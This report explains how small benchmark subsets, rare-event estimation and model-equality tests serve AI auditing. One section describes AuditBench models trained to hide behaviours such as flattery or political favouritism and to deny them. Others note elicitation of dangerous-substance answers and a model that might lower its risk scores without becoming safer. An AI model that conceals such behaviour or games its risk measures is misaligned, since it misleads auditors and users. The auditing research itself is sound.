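Suppose 20 models each score about 60% on the 10,000 items and their errors correlate at 0.5. For sets of 100 items, s is then 3.5 points. The average error across the 20 models is most often about 3 points, but it exceeds 7 points for at least one set in twenty. A set that bad would practically never occur if the models' errors were independent. Testing more models hardly helps, because s would still be 3.4 points with infinitely many.

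The equal correlations are a simplification, but Ling and colleagues found that the errors predicted by their theory closely matched the ones they measured.

BestRand tries to avoid the bad sets. With the default settings and a target of 100 items, it works like this:

1. Draw a random pool of 400 items and run five "probe" models on them.
2. Calculate each probe's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random sets of 100 items from the pool. For each set, compare the probes' averages on the set with their averages on the pool, and add up the squared differences.
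4. Keep the set with the smallest total, and run the models under test on that set only.

Building the set requires model runs only in step 1, which produces 2,000 answers. Running five models on the whole benchmark, as several other methods require, would produce 50,000. However, the pool is a random sample, so if its 400 items are too easy, the chosen 100 will probably be too easy too.

The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. Column headings show the share of items kept. Multimodal benchmarks combine text with images, and in agent benchmarks a model carries out tasks such as operating a computer. ZipBench is another method based on item response theory, designed for cases where few past results are available.

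| Method | Text, 2% | Text, 10% | Text, 50% | Multimodal, 10% | Agent, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 | 2.61 | 4.82 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 | 3.03 | 1.10 | 3.28 | 5.53 |
| Random choice | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 2.88 | 5.96 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 | 6.66 | 7.84 |
| SparseEval (neural network) | 12.53 | 11.70 | 11.80 | 14.00 | 12.65 |
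| SparseEval (linear) | 19.88 | 22.25 | 20.04 | 25.21 | 24.74 |

On text benchmarks, keeping 10% of the items gives an error of 2.67 points with BestRand and 3.17 with random choice. Random choice with 15% of the items has a slightly lower error, 2.51. To match a 100-item BestRand set, random choice would need roughly 40 more items. Building the BestRand set requires 2,000 answers, so it reduces the total number of answers only after about 50 tests. This might be worthwhile for a set that many auditors will use, but not for a single audit.

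The stronger case for BestRand is that it is less likely to select a poor test set. Ling and colleagues counted how often each method's error was as large as those of the worst 30% of random sets, or was larger than the random average. BestRand roughly halved this risk compared with random choice, ZipBench and tinyBenchmarks.

Agent benchmarks probably do worse because they are small. Five of the ten have fewer than 400 items, and 10% of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks is only nine, so the percentages in the table can mislead. A hundred items would be 1% of the provider's 10,000-item benchmark. That is a smaller share than Ling and colleagues tested, but more items than 10% of many of their benchmarks.

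Ling and colleagues have an obvious interest in the result. They ran BestRand and random choice 10,000 times each but the other methods only three times, though a smaller experiment with ten runs of every method except random choice gave similar results. They say compressed benchmarks cannot fully replace the originals, and recommend using the full benchmark for final evaluations where possible.

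### Why SparseEval's results differ so much

The two papers that tested SparseEval give very different accounts of it. The method trains a small neural network to predict a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a set of items. It then repeatedly replaces the item that matters least to the network with one that might explain the network's remaining errors. With 100 items, Zhang, Guo and colleagues report mean absolute errors of 0.8 points on MMLU, 1.2 on ARC and 1.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Choosing items at random would normally give much larger errors. In their tests, tinyBenchmarks also did fairly well, with errors of 1.8 to 2.4 points.

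Ling and colleagues found an average error of almost 12 points for the same method on text benchmarks, even when it kept half of the items.

Most of this gap probably arises because Ling and colleagues gave every method past results from only five models. A neural network can't learn much about turning 100 answers into a score from five examples, and extra items don't help because they add inputs without adding examples. When Ling and colleagues provided results from up to 1,000 models on 12 benchmarks, the methods that learn from past results improved, and the best of them performed about as well as BestRand.

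So both sets of figures could be right for the conditions in which they were measured. A provider that quotes an error of under 1 point for its 100 prompts should also say how many models it used to choose the prompts, and whether it measured the error on different models.

### Scores, rankings and single answers

A compact test set can agree with the full benchmark in three ways. It can give the same average score, rank models in the same order, or show which of the benchmark's individual items a model would get right.

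Small test sets are often better at ranking models than at estimating their scores, because the choice of items can shift all the scores in the same direction. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the full benchmark, and 66%, 76% and 86% on the compact set. The compact set ranks them correctly, but every score is 6 points too high. When two models take the same 100 items, an unusually easy or hard selection tends to affect both, so much of the error cancels when their scores are compared. If each scores about 60% and their errors correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.9 points, compared with 6.9 if each model took its own random set of 100 items.

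Researchers often compare rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, random sets with 10% of the items averaged 0.903 on text benchmarks and 0.842 on agent benchmarks. BestRand averaged 0.904 and 0.843, almost no improvement. This makes sense because BestRand mainly corrects shifts that affect all models together, which do not change their order.

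The averages also hide big differences between benchmarks. GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, each have about 540 items. A random 10% of the items gave a correlation of 0.57 on GPQA and 0.97 on IFEval. One possible reason is that the models' GPQA scores are closer together, so a small error can change their order.

Single answers are harder to predict than average scores. Two models that both score 80% can fail on completely different items, so that they differ on 40% of the benchmark. Uebayashi and colleagues held back some models' answers and predicted them from the rest. Given one right and one wrong answer, both their methods and ordinary item response theory assigned the higher probability to the right one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for estimating averages, but it isn't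 accurate enough to tell an auditor that a model will handle a particular case. This limitation is serious in safety testing, where a few rare failures can matter more than the average.

### Does careful selection beat chance?

Ling and colleagues say that a small test set closely matches the full benchmark, at least with their method. Uebayashi and colleagues agree, though their test was unusual. They took three benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and added bad questions until they made up half the total. To create a bad question, they replaced the image, the text or both with material from other questions. They then tested how well each method recovered the ranking of 24 models (23 on one of the benchmarks) on the original questions.

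One of their two methods reached a Spearman correlation of 0.9 on the MMMU benchmark with only 3% of the items. The methods also avoided bad questions on MMMU: even when they kept half of the items, only 24% of their choices were bad, compared with about 50% expected in a random set. But on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, the other method needed 30% of the items to reach 0.9, and random choice did about as well at that size. The experiment shows that selection helps when a benchmark contains many bad questions, but it is weaker evidence for benchmarks whose makers have already checked the questions.

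*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The study used results from 12 models on 29,309 items and chose the items with the highest Fisher information. One version used a single best estimate of each item's difficulty, and the other averaged over the uncertainty in that estimate. The study used Kendall's τ, which measures how many pairs of models appear in the same order, to compare the resulting rankings with the ranking from all items.

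With 100 items, scored by simple accuracy, the first version gave a τ of 0.68, which means it put about 84% of pairs in the right order. The second version gave 0.81, or about 91% of pairs. The random sets Mandujano Reyes drew for comparison averaged 0.79 and 0.83. At 1,000 items, the first version still gave 0.69, while random choice gave 0.89. He concludes that neither version reliably beats random choice.

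The worked item above suggests why the single-estimate version does so badly. An item gives much information only about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Under the single-estimate version, 88% of the items had almost no information about a model at the top of the ability range. Averaging over the uncertainty reduced that share to 6.5%.

Mandujano Reyes acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. His reference ranking came from the same statistical model that he used to score the small sets, so almost any reasonable set could recover it. Earlier work with this kind of selection used human preferences as an outside reference, but he could not reconstruct that reference because several of the models were no longer on public leaderboards.

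He also reports that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models had clearly different estimated abilities. This is surprising, because the standard error of a plain score on 29,309 items is only about 0.3 points. But the finding applies to estimated abilities rather than scores, and the approximation he used may have caused some of the overlap between the models' estimates. It therefore doesn't prove that the full benchmark can't rank 12 models.

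Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, the largest comparison by people outside the teams that built the existing methods. Their simple baseline picked items at random and used a regression on past results to predict the missing answers. It beat most of the existing methods, which suggests that making good use of the answers matters more than choosing the items carefully.

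Choosing items for variety doesn't solve the problem either. Ling and colleagues tested four methods that choose items using only the prompt text, for example by picking items that are as different from each other as possible. With 20% of the items, these methods often had much larger errors than random choice. A set that covers every topic evenly can have a far higher share of unusual items than the full benchmark, which makes its average score misleading.

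Selecting items carefully can work better than selecting them at random, but the advantage is usually small unless there are many past results or many bad questions. An auditor who can run more items will often gain as much by adding random ones.

### Models unlike the ones used to build the set

Any method that learns from past results assumes that the next model will resemble earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that all the methods they tested depend on this. When they built test sets using weaker models and tried them on stronger ones, the predictions got much worse, and few methods beat the average from a simple random sample. A method they developed did, but only modestly. They conclude that benchmark prediction fails "at the evaluation frontier", where people most need it.

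Ling and colleagues tested the same problem in several ways, keeping 20% of the items. When they built the sets with older models and tested them on newer ones, the average error was 2.0 points for random choice, 2.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 1.7 for BestRand. The pattern was similar when they separated models by family or by score. Except for BestRand, every method that learns from past results did worse than random choice. BestRand relies less on past models, using them only to reject unbalanced sets before taking a plain average.

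In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez and colleagues weighted test items to rank models by helpfulness or honesty, as judged by reward models (models trained to imitate people's ratings), rather than to predict a benchmark score. They learned the weights from small and medium-sized models and applied them to models with more than 70 billion parameters. For helpfulness, the reweighted items put 78% of pairs of models in the right order with one reward model, but only 62% with another, which was no better than using the single most suitable task.

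Some information about items therefore carries over to larger models, at least for ranking. But researchers needed a lot of data, around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, unless they already knew which models to use. Accurate ranking also gives an auditor little evidence about whether a predicted score of 80% is right.

The same experiment shows that even a compact set that perfectly matched a benchmark would share its failure to measure what users care about. Without any reweighting, the full benchmarks ranked only 54.2% of pairs of large models in the same order as the first reward model's helpfulness judgements, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54.0% for tinyBenchmarks and 56.4% for metabench.

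Choosing items at random has an important advantage when testing a provider's newest model, because the standard error depends on the number of items and the model's own score, and requires no assumption about earlier models. This advantage is lost if the provider trains the model on the chosen items.

### Predicting whole benchmarks

Some researchers predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been run on. They arrange known scores in a table, with models in rows and benchmarks in columns, and estimate the missing scores from patterns in the known ones. BenchPress, the method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), does this for 133 benchmarks. Its developers also try to work out when a prediction is reliable, based on how much different predictors disagree and on features of each benchmark, such as how widely models' scores vary on it. In some tests, they hide half of the relevant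 data to see whether the predictions get worse.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a single method that can estimate a score from a few new answers or fill in a missing score from old ones. The earlier models need not all have answered the same prompts, which helps because stored answers often come from different projects. The researchers test the method with as few as one new query per model and benchmark, and prove that it is at least as query-efficient as methods that use only matching prompts.

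These predictions could help an auditor decide which claims to check more closely, such as a claimed score of 80% when the model's other scores suggest 65%. But a prediction only describes how models with similar scores usually perform. If the provider's model is unusual in the area the auditor cares about, its scores on other benchmarks may not show it.

### What about synthetic items?

The selection methods described here all choose from existing items, so their error figures can't be applied to a set of newly written prompts. ZipBench creates synthetic data, but this consists of extra rows of past results, generated by majority votes among real models, and the questions are unchanged. Uebayashi and colleagues made bad questions, but only as items that a selection method should avoid.

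The standard error formula assumes that the items are a random sample from the benchmark, so it doesn't apply to newly written questions. Suppose a provider uses a language model to write 100 questions in the style of the benchmark, and they are slightly easier, so most models score 5 points higher on them. Writing 1,000 questions in the same way would reduce the random error, but most models would still score 5 points higher than on the benchmark.

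A provider can measure this bias by comparing scores on the synthetic set with scores on the full benchmark, for models that weren't used to write the questions. It should then do the same with 100 random items from the benchmark. If the random items predict the full benchmark score more accurately, there is little reason to use the synthetic ones for that purpose.

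## Can a small test set catch rare or harmful behaviour?

A test set can predict a benchmark score accurately and still miss a dangerous behaviour, because a rare failure barely changes an average. Suppose the provider's model gives a dangerous answer to 1 prompt in 1,000. On the 10,000-item benchmark, this would affect about 10 items and lower the score by at most 0.1 points. The standard error of a score from 100 random items is about 4 points, so an auditor could not detect the drop. But if users sent the model a million prompts a day, it would give about 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

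### What 100 random prompts can detect

If a behaviour appears on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random prompts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model shows a behaviour with probability p = 1/1,000 on each test, an auditor who runs n = 100 independent tests has a 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, chance of seeing it at least once.

| How often the behaviour appears | Chance of seeing it in 100 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
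|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 30,000 |

An auditor who sees no failures in 100 random prompts can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 3%, a clean run of 100 would happen only about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit is about 3%. For n clean prompts, the limit is roughly 3/n. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson on such limits. But 3% is a weak guarantee for dangerous behaviour, because a model that answers a million prompts a day could still give up to 30,000 dangerous answers a day.

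The limit also assumes that the 100 prompts are a random sample of what users send. If the provider picked them, or took them from a benchmark of exam questions, a test with no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

Auditors also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a method for deciding when to stop looking for them. It bounds the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the probability was below 10%. Using an automatic labeller reduced the number of sessions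 that needed careful labels to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

These numbers are large because the agents failed often (in up to a fifth of sessions) and in many different ways. A system that almost never fails would need fewer sessions, because the 3/n limit applies to new kinds of failure as well as known ones.

### One answer per prompt

A language model may answer a prompt safely one time and harmfully the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. When they took only each model's favoured answer, four of the five models answered harmfully on at most 1.6% of requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, those four models gave at least one harmful answer to between 18% and 74% of requests.

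An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers would flag about 63% of the requests through those errors alone. The lowest figure was 18%, for Olmo-3-7B, so this judge probably makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Even so, if all 100 of a provider's recorded answers are refusals, an auditor can learn little from them about how often the model would refuse the same 100 prompts.

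Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the altered version than the original, it counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. However, the method requires the model's weights.

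*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using an altered model by spending more samples on partial answers that seem likely to end in a failure. They identify those answers from the model's internal representations, so this method also needs more than black-box access.

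A model can also answer a fixed prompt safely almost every time but often answer an ordinary paraphrase of it harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer the original harmfully about once in a million tries, and the worst rewrite 19% of the time.

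### Items aimed at a known failure

A small set can easily detect a rare behaviour if its designer knows what to look for. Suppose 1 user prompt in 1,000 is about health insurance, and the model that favours one insurer steers people towards it in half of its answers to those prompts. The behaviour then appears on 1 prompt in 2,000, so 100 random prompts would have only a 5% chance of revealing it, compared with 97% for five prompts about health insurance.

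Targeted items can also give much tighter limits. If the model shows no steering on 20 random prompts about health insurance, the 95% upper limit for such prompts is about 14%. These prompts make up 1 in 1,000 of all prompts, so the limit for ordinary use is 0.014%. An auditor would need more than 21,000 random prompts from ordinary use to get the same limit.

Targeted test items work only for the failure their designer had in mind. An auditor who gets twenty clean answers about insurance has learned nothing about whether the model also favours one bank. The auditor also has to know how common insurance questions are in ordinary use to convert a failure rate on targeted items into a rate for ordinary use.

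### Small versions of safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks are large collections of items aimed at known harms. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested how far six of them can shrink. It applied item response theory, with "ability" standing for how safely a model behaves, and compared choosing items adaptively for each model with using the same static list for all models. A provider would publish the static list.

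The measure of success was Spearman's correlation between the rankings of ten held-out models on the small set and on the full benchmark. The table gives the number of items that adaptive selection needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, followed by the correlations for a static list and for random items at the same size. The static list comes from repeatedly adding the item that most reduces uncertainty about earlier models' abilities.

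| Benchmark | Full size | Items needed (adaptive) | Static list | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, random selection had nearly caught up with adaptive selection by 38 items, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.94. On HarmBench, random items did as well as chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needed. These results fit the earlier finding that careful selection is only modestly better than random selection, though its advantage is large on some safety benchmarks when the set is very small.

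Spagliardi and colleagues report only how well the rankings agree, not how far each model's score on the small set is from its full score. This is a serious gap because an auditor usually needs to know whether a particular model is safe enough, and a model that ranks first out of ten can still give dangerous answers.

Static selection can also miss new failures. It discards items on which all the earlier models behaved the same way, because those items can't help rank them. If every earlier model safely refused a certain request, static selection drops that request, and the short list can't show when a new model complies with it.

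Spagliardi and colleagues also acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait. A model may refuse direct requests for harmful help but follow malicious instructions hidden in a document, and a single ability score can't represent both.

### Searching for hidden behaviours

Researchers can test how well auditors find an unknown behaviour by training models to have one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

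They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents that described the behaviour. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to admit it, using a weaker method for half of the models and a stronger one for the rest.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens (pieces of text) and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

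| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw text passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many answers in which the model writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the agent's tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

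In the three most successful approaches, a second model wrote a varied batch of inputs for the agent. All three require control over the format of the conversation, which an ordinary chat interface does not give. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had stronger training against it.

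The closest thing to a fixed list of prompts in Sheshadri and colleagues' study was Petri, the automated auditor that found the owl and Fanta preferences. Here it developed 106 standard starting instructions into conversations, and the agent could read reports on the 50 most suspicious ones. The agent did slightly worse with these reports than with chat alone, partly because the standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, while many of the hidden behaviours are about something else. Another reason is that the agent relied too much on the reports and asked the model about a third as many questions of its own.

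A list of 100 prompts would probably catch behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. It would be less likely to catch behaviours that need a particular trigger. One model's favouritism towards Anthropic staff appears only if the user seems to work there. Another model becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, which single-reply prompts could not reveal.

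An auditor limited to a published list also can't follow up on clues. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs using only chat. With a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain language, it succeeded in 14. The agent can use the output of such tools as a hint about which topic to ask about next.

These success rates may be too optimistic for real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, so behaviours spread more widely through it could be harder to find.

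### Forecasting from near misses

An auditor who sees no failures may still be able to estimate how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always get a safe answer, but is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

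They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that a plot of log S(ψ) against ψ is often roughly a straight line at the highest scores, where S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each further factor of ten, the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

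Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

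Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation if the auditor has access to the model's output probabilities. An auditor who sees only text would have to sample many answers to each prompt. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller test, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. None of their forecasts went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompt as the evaluators.

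Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case successfully, using their importance-sampling estimates. But they used 30% of their rewritten requests to forecast the worst case in the other 70%, which is only a little more than twice as many prompts. They split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both sets.

Results on real user prompts are less encouraging. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, to forecast the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and was too low by a factor of about 60.

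The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range and that the evaluation includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up 1 in 1,000 of what users send, 100 random prompts will probably include none of it. The line then describes only the other prompts, and extending it does not predict failures on the dangerous kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training on the WildChat prompts cut it by a factor of 3.2. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model might learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

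## How many prompts does it take to recognise a model or notice that it has changed?

A small test set works much better for recognising a model than for finding its rare failures, because almost every answer contains some evidence of which model wrote it. An auditor may need one prompt or several hundred, depending on which other models could have written the answers and how similar they are.

### Teaching sets

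Learning theorists have studied a simple version of this problem, in which the answers come from one function in a class of possible functions. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) gives the standard definition of a teaching set for a function, which is a set of labelled examples that only that function in the class fits completely. Anyone who knows the class can therefore identify the function from those examples alone.

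Suppose the 10,000 benchmark items run from easiest to hardest, and every model gets all the items right up to some point and all the later ones wrong. An auditor can then check the provider's claim of 80% with two items, because a model that gets item 8,000 right and item 8,001 wrong must score exactly 80%. An auditor with no claim to check has to search for the point where the answers turn wrong, which takes up to 14 items if each answer halves the remaining range.

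Slightly more complicated functions need only slightly more examples. Suppose each item is a point on a grid of length and difficulty, and a straight line separates the items a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The smallest teaching set for such a function has three or four points, according to *On the number of two-dimensional threshold functions* (Alekseyev, 2018).

Real models' errors do not follow such a simple pattern. If any pattern of right and wrong answers is possible, two models that match on 9,999 items can still differ on the last one, so an auditor must test all 10,000 to be sure of telling them apart. With unlimited inputs, no finite test set is enough, because some other function always agrees on every tested input and differs on an untested one. A language model accepts a limited number of inputs, but there are far too many to test. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256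 tokens, which allows about 10^51 different prompts of just ten tokens.

Every practical method therefore has to narrow the class of models it considers. Some methods assume that the model is on a known list, and others assume that two different models will answer many ordinary prompts differently.

### Choosing from a list of suspects

A fingerprint is a set of inputs and answers that distinguishes one model from others. Early methods used specially constructed inputs, but Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) showed in *FBI* that ordinary photographs work well for image classifiers. They collected 35 published classifiers and made modified versions, for instance by compressing the weights or blurring the input, for a total of more than 1,000 models.

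The auditor first runs every candidate model on a pool of photographs and stores the answers. The auditor then sends the unknown model the photograph that should eliminate the most candidates, rules out those whose stored answers differ from the unknown model's, and repeats. When this method confirmed or rejected a guess about the model, it took at most three photographs, and usually one. Working out which original model the unknown model came from, without a first guess, took at most five. In a few cases, two versions of the same original gave identical answers to every photograph in the pool, so the method could not tell them apart.

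Richer answers reduce the number of queries. When the classifier returned its five likeliest classes instead of one, a single photograph was enough to identify 90% of the model families. (The same richness means that published answers can reveal a lot about a model.)

These small numbers apply only if the auditor already has the model on the list. For a modified version that nobody has catalogued, Maho and colleagues measure how strongly its answers depend on those of a known model:

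D = 1 − I / min(H₁, H₂)

Here I is the mutual information, or how much knowing one model's answers helps you predict the other's, and H₁ and H₂ measure how varied each model's answers are. Suppose two classifiers each get half of 100 photographs right. If both are right or both are wrong on 90 of them, D is 0.47. If that number is only 50, the average for unrelated models, D is 1.

This comparison needs a larger sample because unrelated classifiers can match by chance on a small one. Two unrelated classifiers that each get half the photographs right would match on at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time, but on at least 80 out of 100 less than once in a billion tries.

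But this assumes, as Maho and colleagues do, that unrelated models make independent mistakes. That assumption is doubtful for language models, since Ling and colleagues found that the same items tend to be hard for different models. Shared failures are therefore weaker evidence that one language model is a copy of another.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Asking a language model what it is would be easier, but the answer is not much use. Cai and colleagues put such questions to several models 500 times each. The answers identified at most the model's family and developer, and questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time.

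The wording of a single answer isn't enough to detect a subtle change in a model, so a test has to combine weak evidence from many answers. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized version, using 10,000 training examples from each. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although classifiers of this kind can tell quite different models apart about 98% of the time.

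Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by comparing two samples. One sample comes from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the API, with the same prompts and settings. Their main test works as follows:

1. Take 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia, and collect an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. This makes about 250 answers on each side.
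2. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Calculate the distance between the two samples, using the formula below.
4. Estimate how often a distance that large would arise if the two sources were identical.

The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With y and y′ for answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ for answers from the API, and k for the number of matching positions, it is

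MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E is an average over pairs. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the API match at 14, and one from each match at only 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If the API runs the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero.

The auditor can use a permutation test for the last step. The auditor pools the answers, shuffles them into two new groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, identical sources would produce such a result about 0.8% of the time, and the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

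Counting matching positions is crude, but it works better on small samples than looking for identical answers, because long answers may never repeat exactly. However, two models could give different answers and still have the same average number of matches, and this test would never separate them.

The power of a test is the chance that it flags a model that really is different. With ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). Power was much lower against a model stored at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. When a different model replaced the original entirely, power was 100% for most pairs and about 75% for closely related Llama models.

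Cai and colleagues got much worse results with quantized versions of smaller models. Power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which is what false alarms alone would produce. They used similar prompts and answer lengths, so an auditor should not count on 77.4% for any particular model or kind of quantization.

### What the test found on commercial services

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a model as served by one company) in the summer of 2024. The endpoints came from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. The test flagged 11 of the 31 as different from Meta's weights, including all of Perplexity's and several of Amazon's. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

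The researchers accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. A flag shows that the answers differ, but not why, or whether the company meant to deceive anyone. At the time, only two of the companies disclosed changes that would alter the answers. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

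The same method can detect change over time. The auditor collects answers from the API today and compares them with new ones next month. Because this requires no access to the weights, it is one of the few options for a closed model. The comparison needs several recorded answers to each prompt. Ten answers to each of the provider's 100 prompts would make 1,000, four times as many as Gao and colleagues used on each side of their main comparison.

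An auditor who repeats the test every night also has to allow for false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged model would fail about 18 times a year.

### Tests that need only one answer per prompt

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, moved most of the work to the auditor's own computer. Their test requires one API answer per prompt, plus many answers to the same prompt from a trusted local copy of the model. It scores each answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens appear. It then ranks the API's answer against the local ones, so an answer that scores above 93 of 100 local answers has a rank of 0.93.

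If the API runs the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the n ranks. Four perfectly spaced ranks (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02. If all four are 1, because the API keeps choosing tokens that the local model considers unlikely, the result is 1.33.

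Zhu and colleagues report that, for a fixed number of API queries, their test had more power than the MMD test in every setting they tried. It also works with ordinary user prompts, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the audit.

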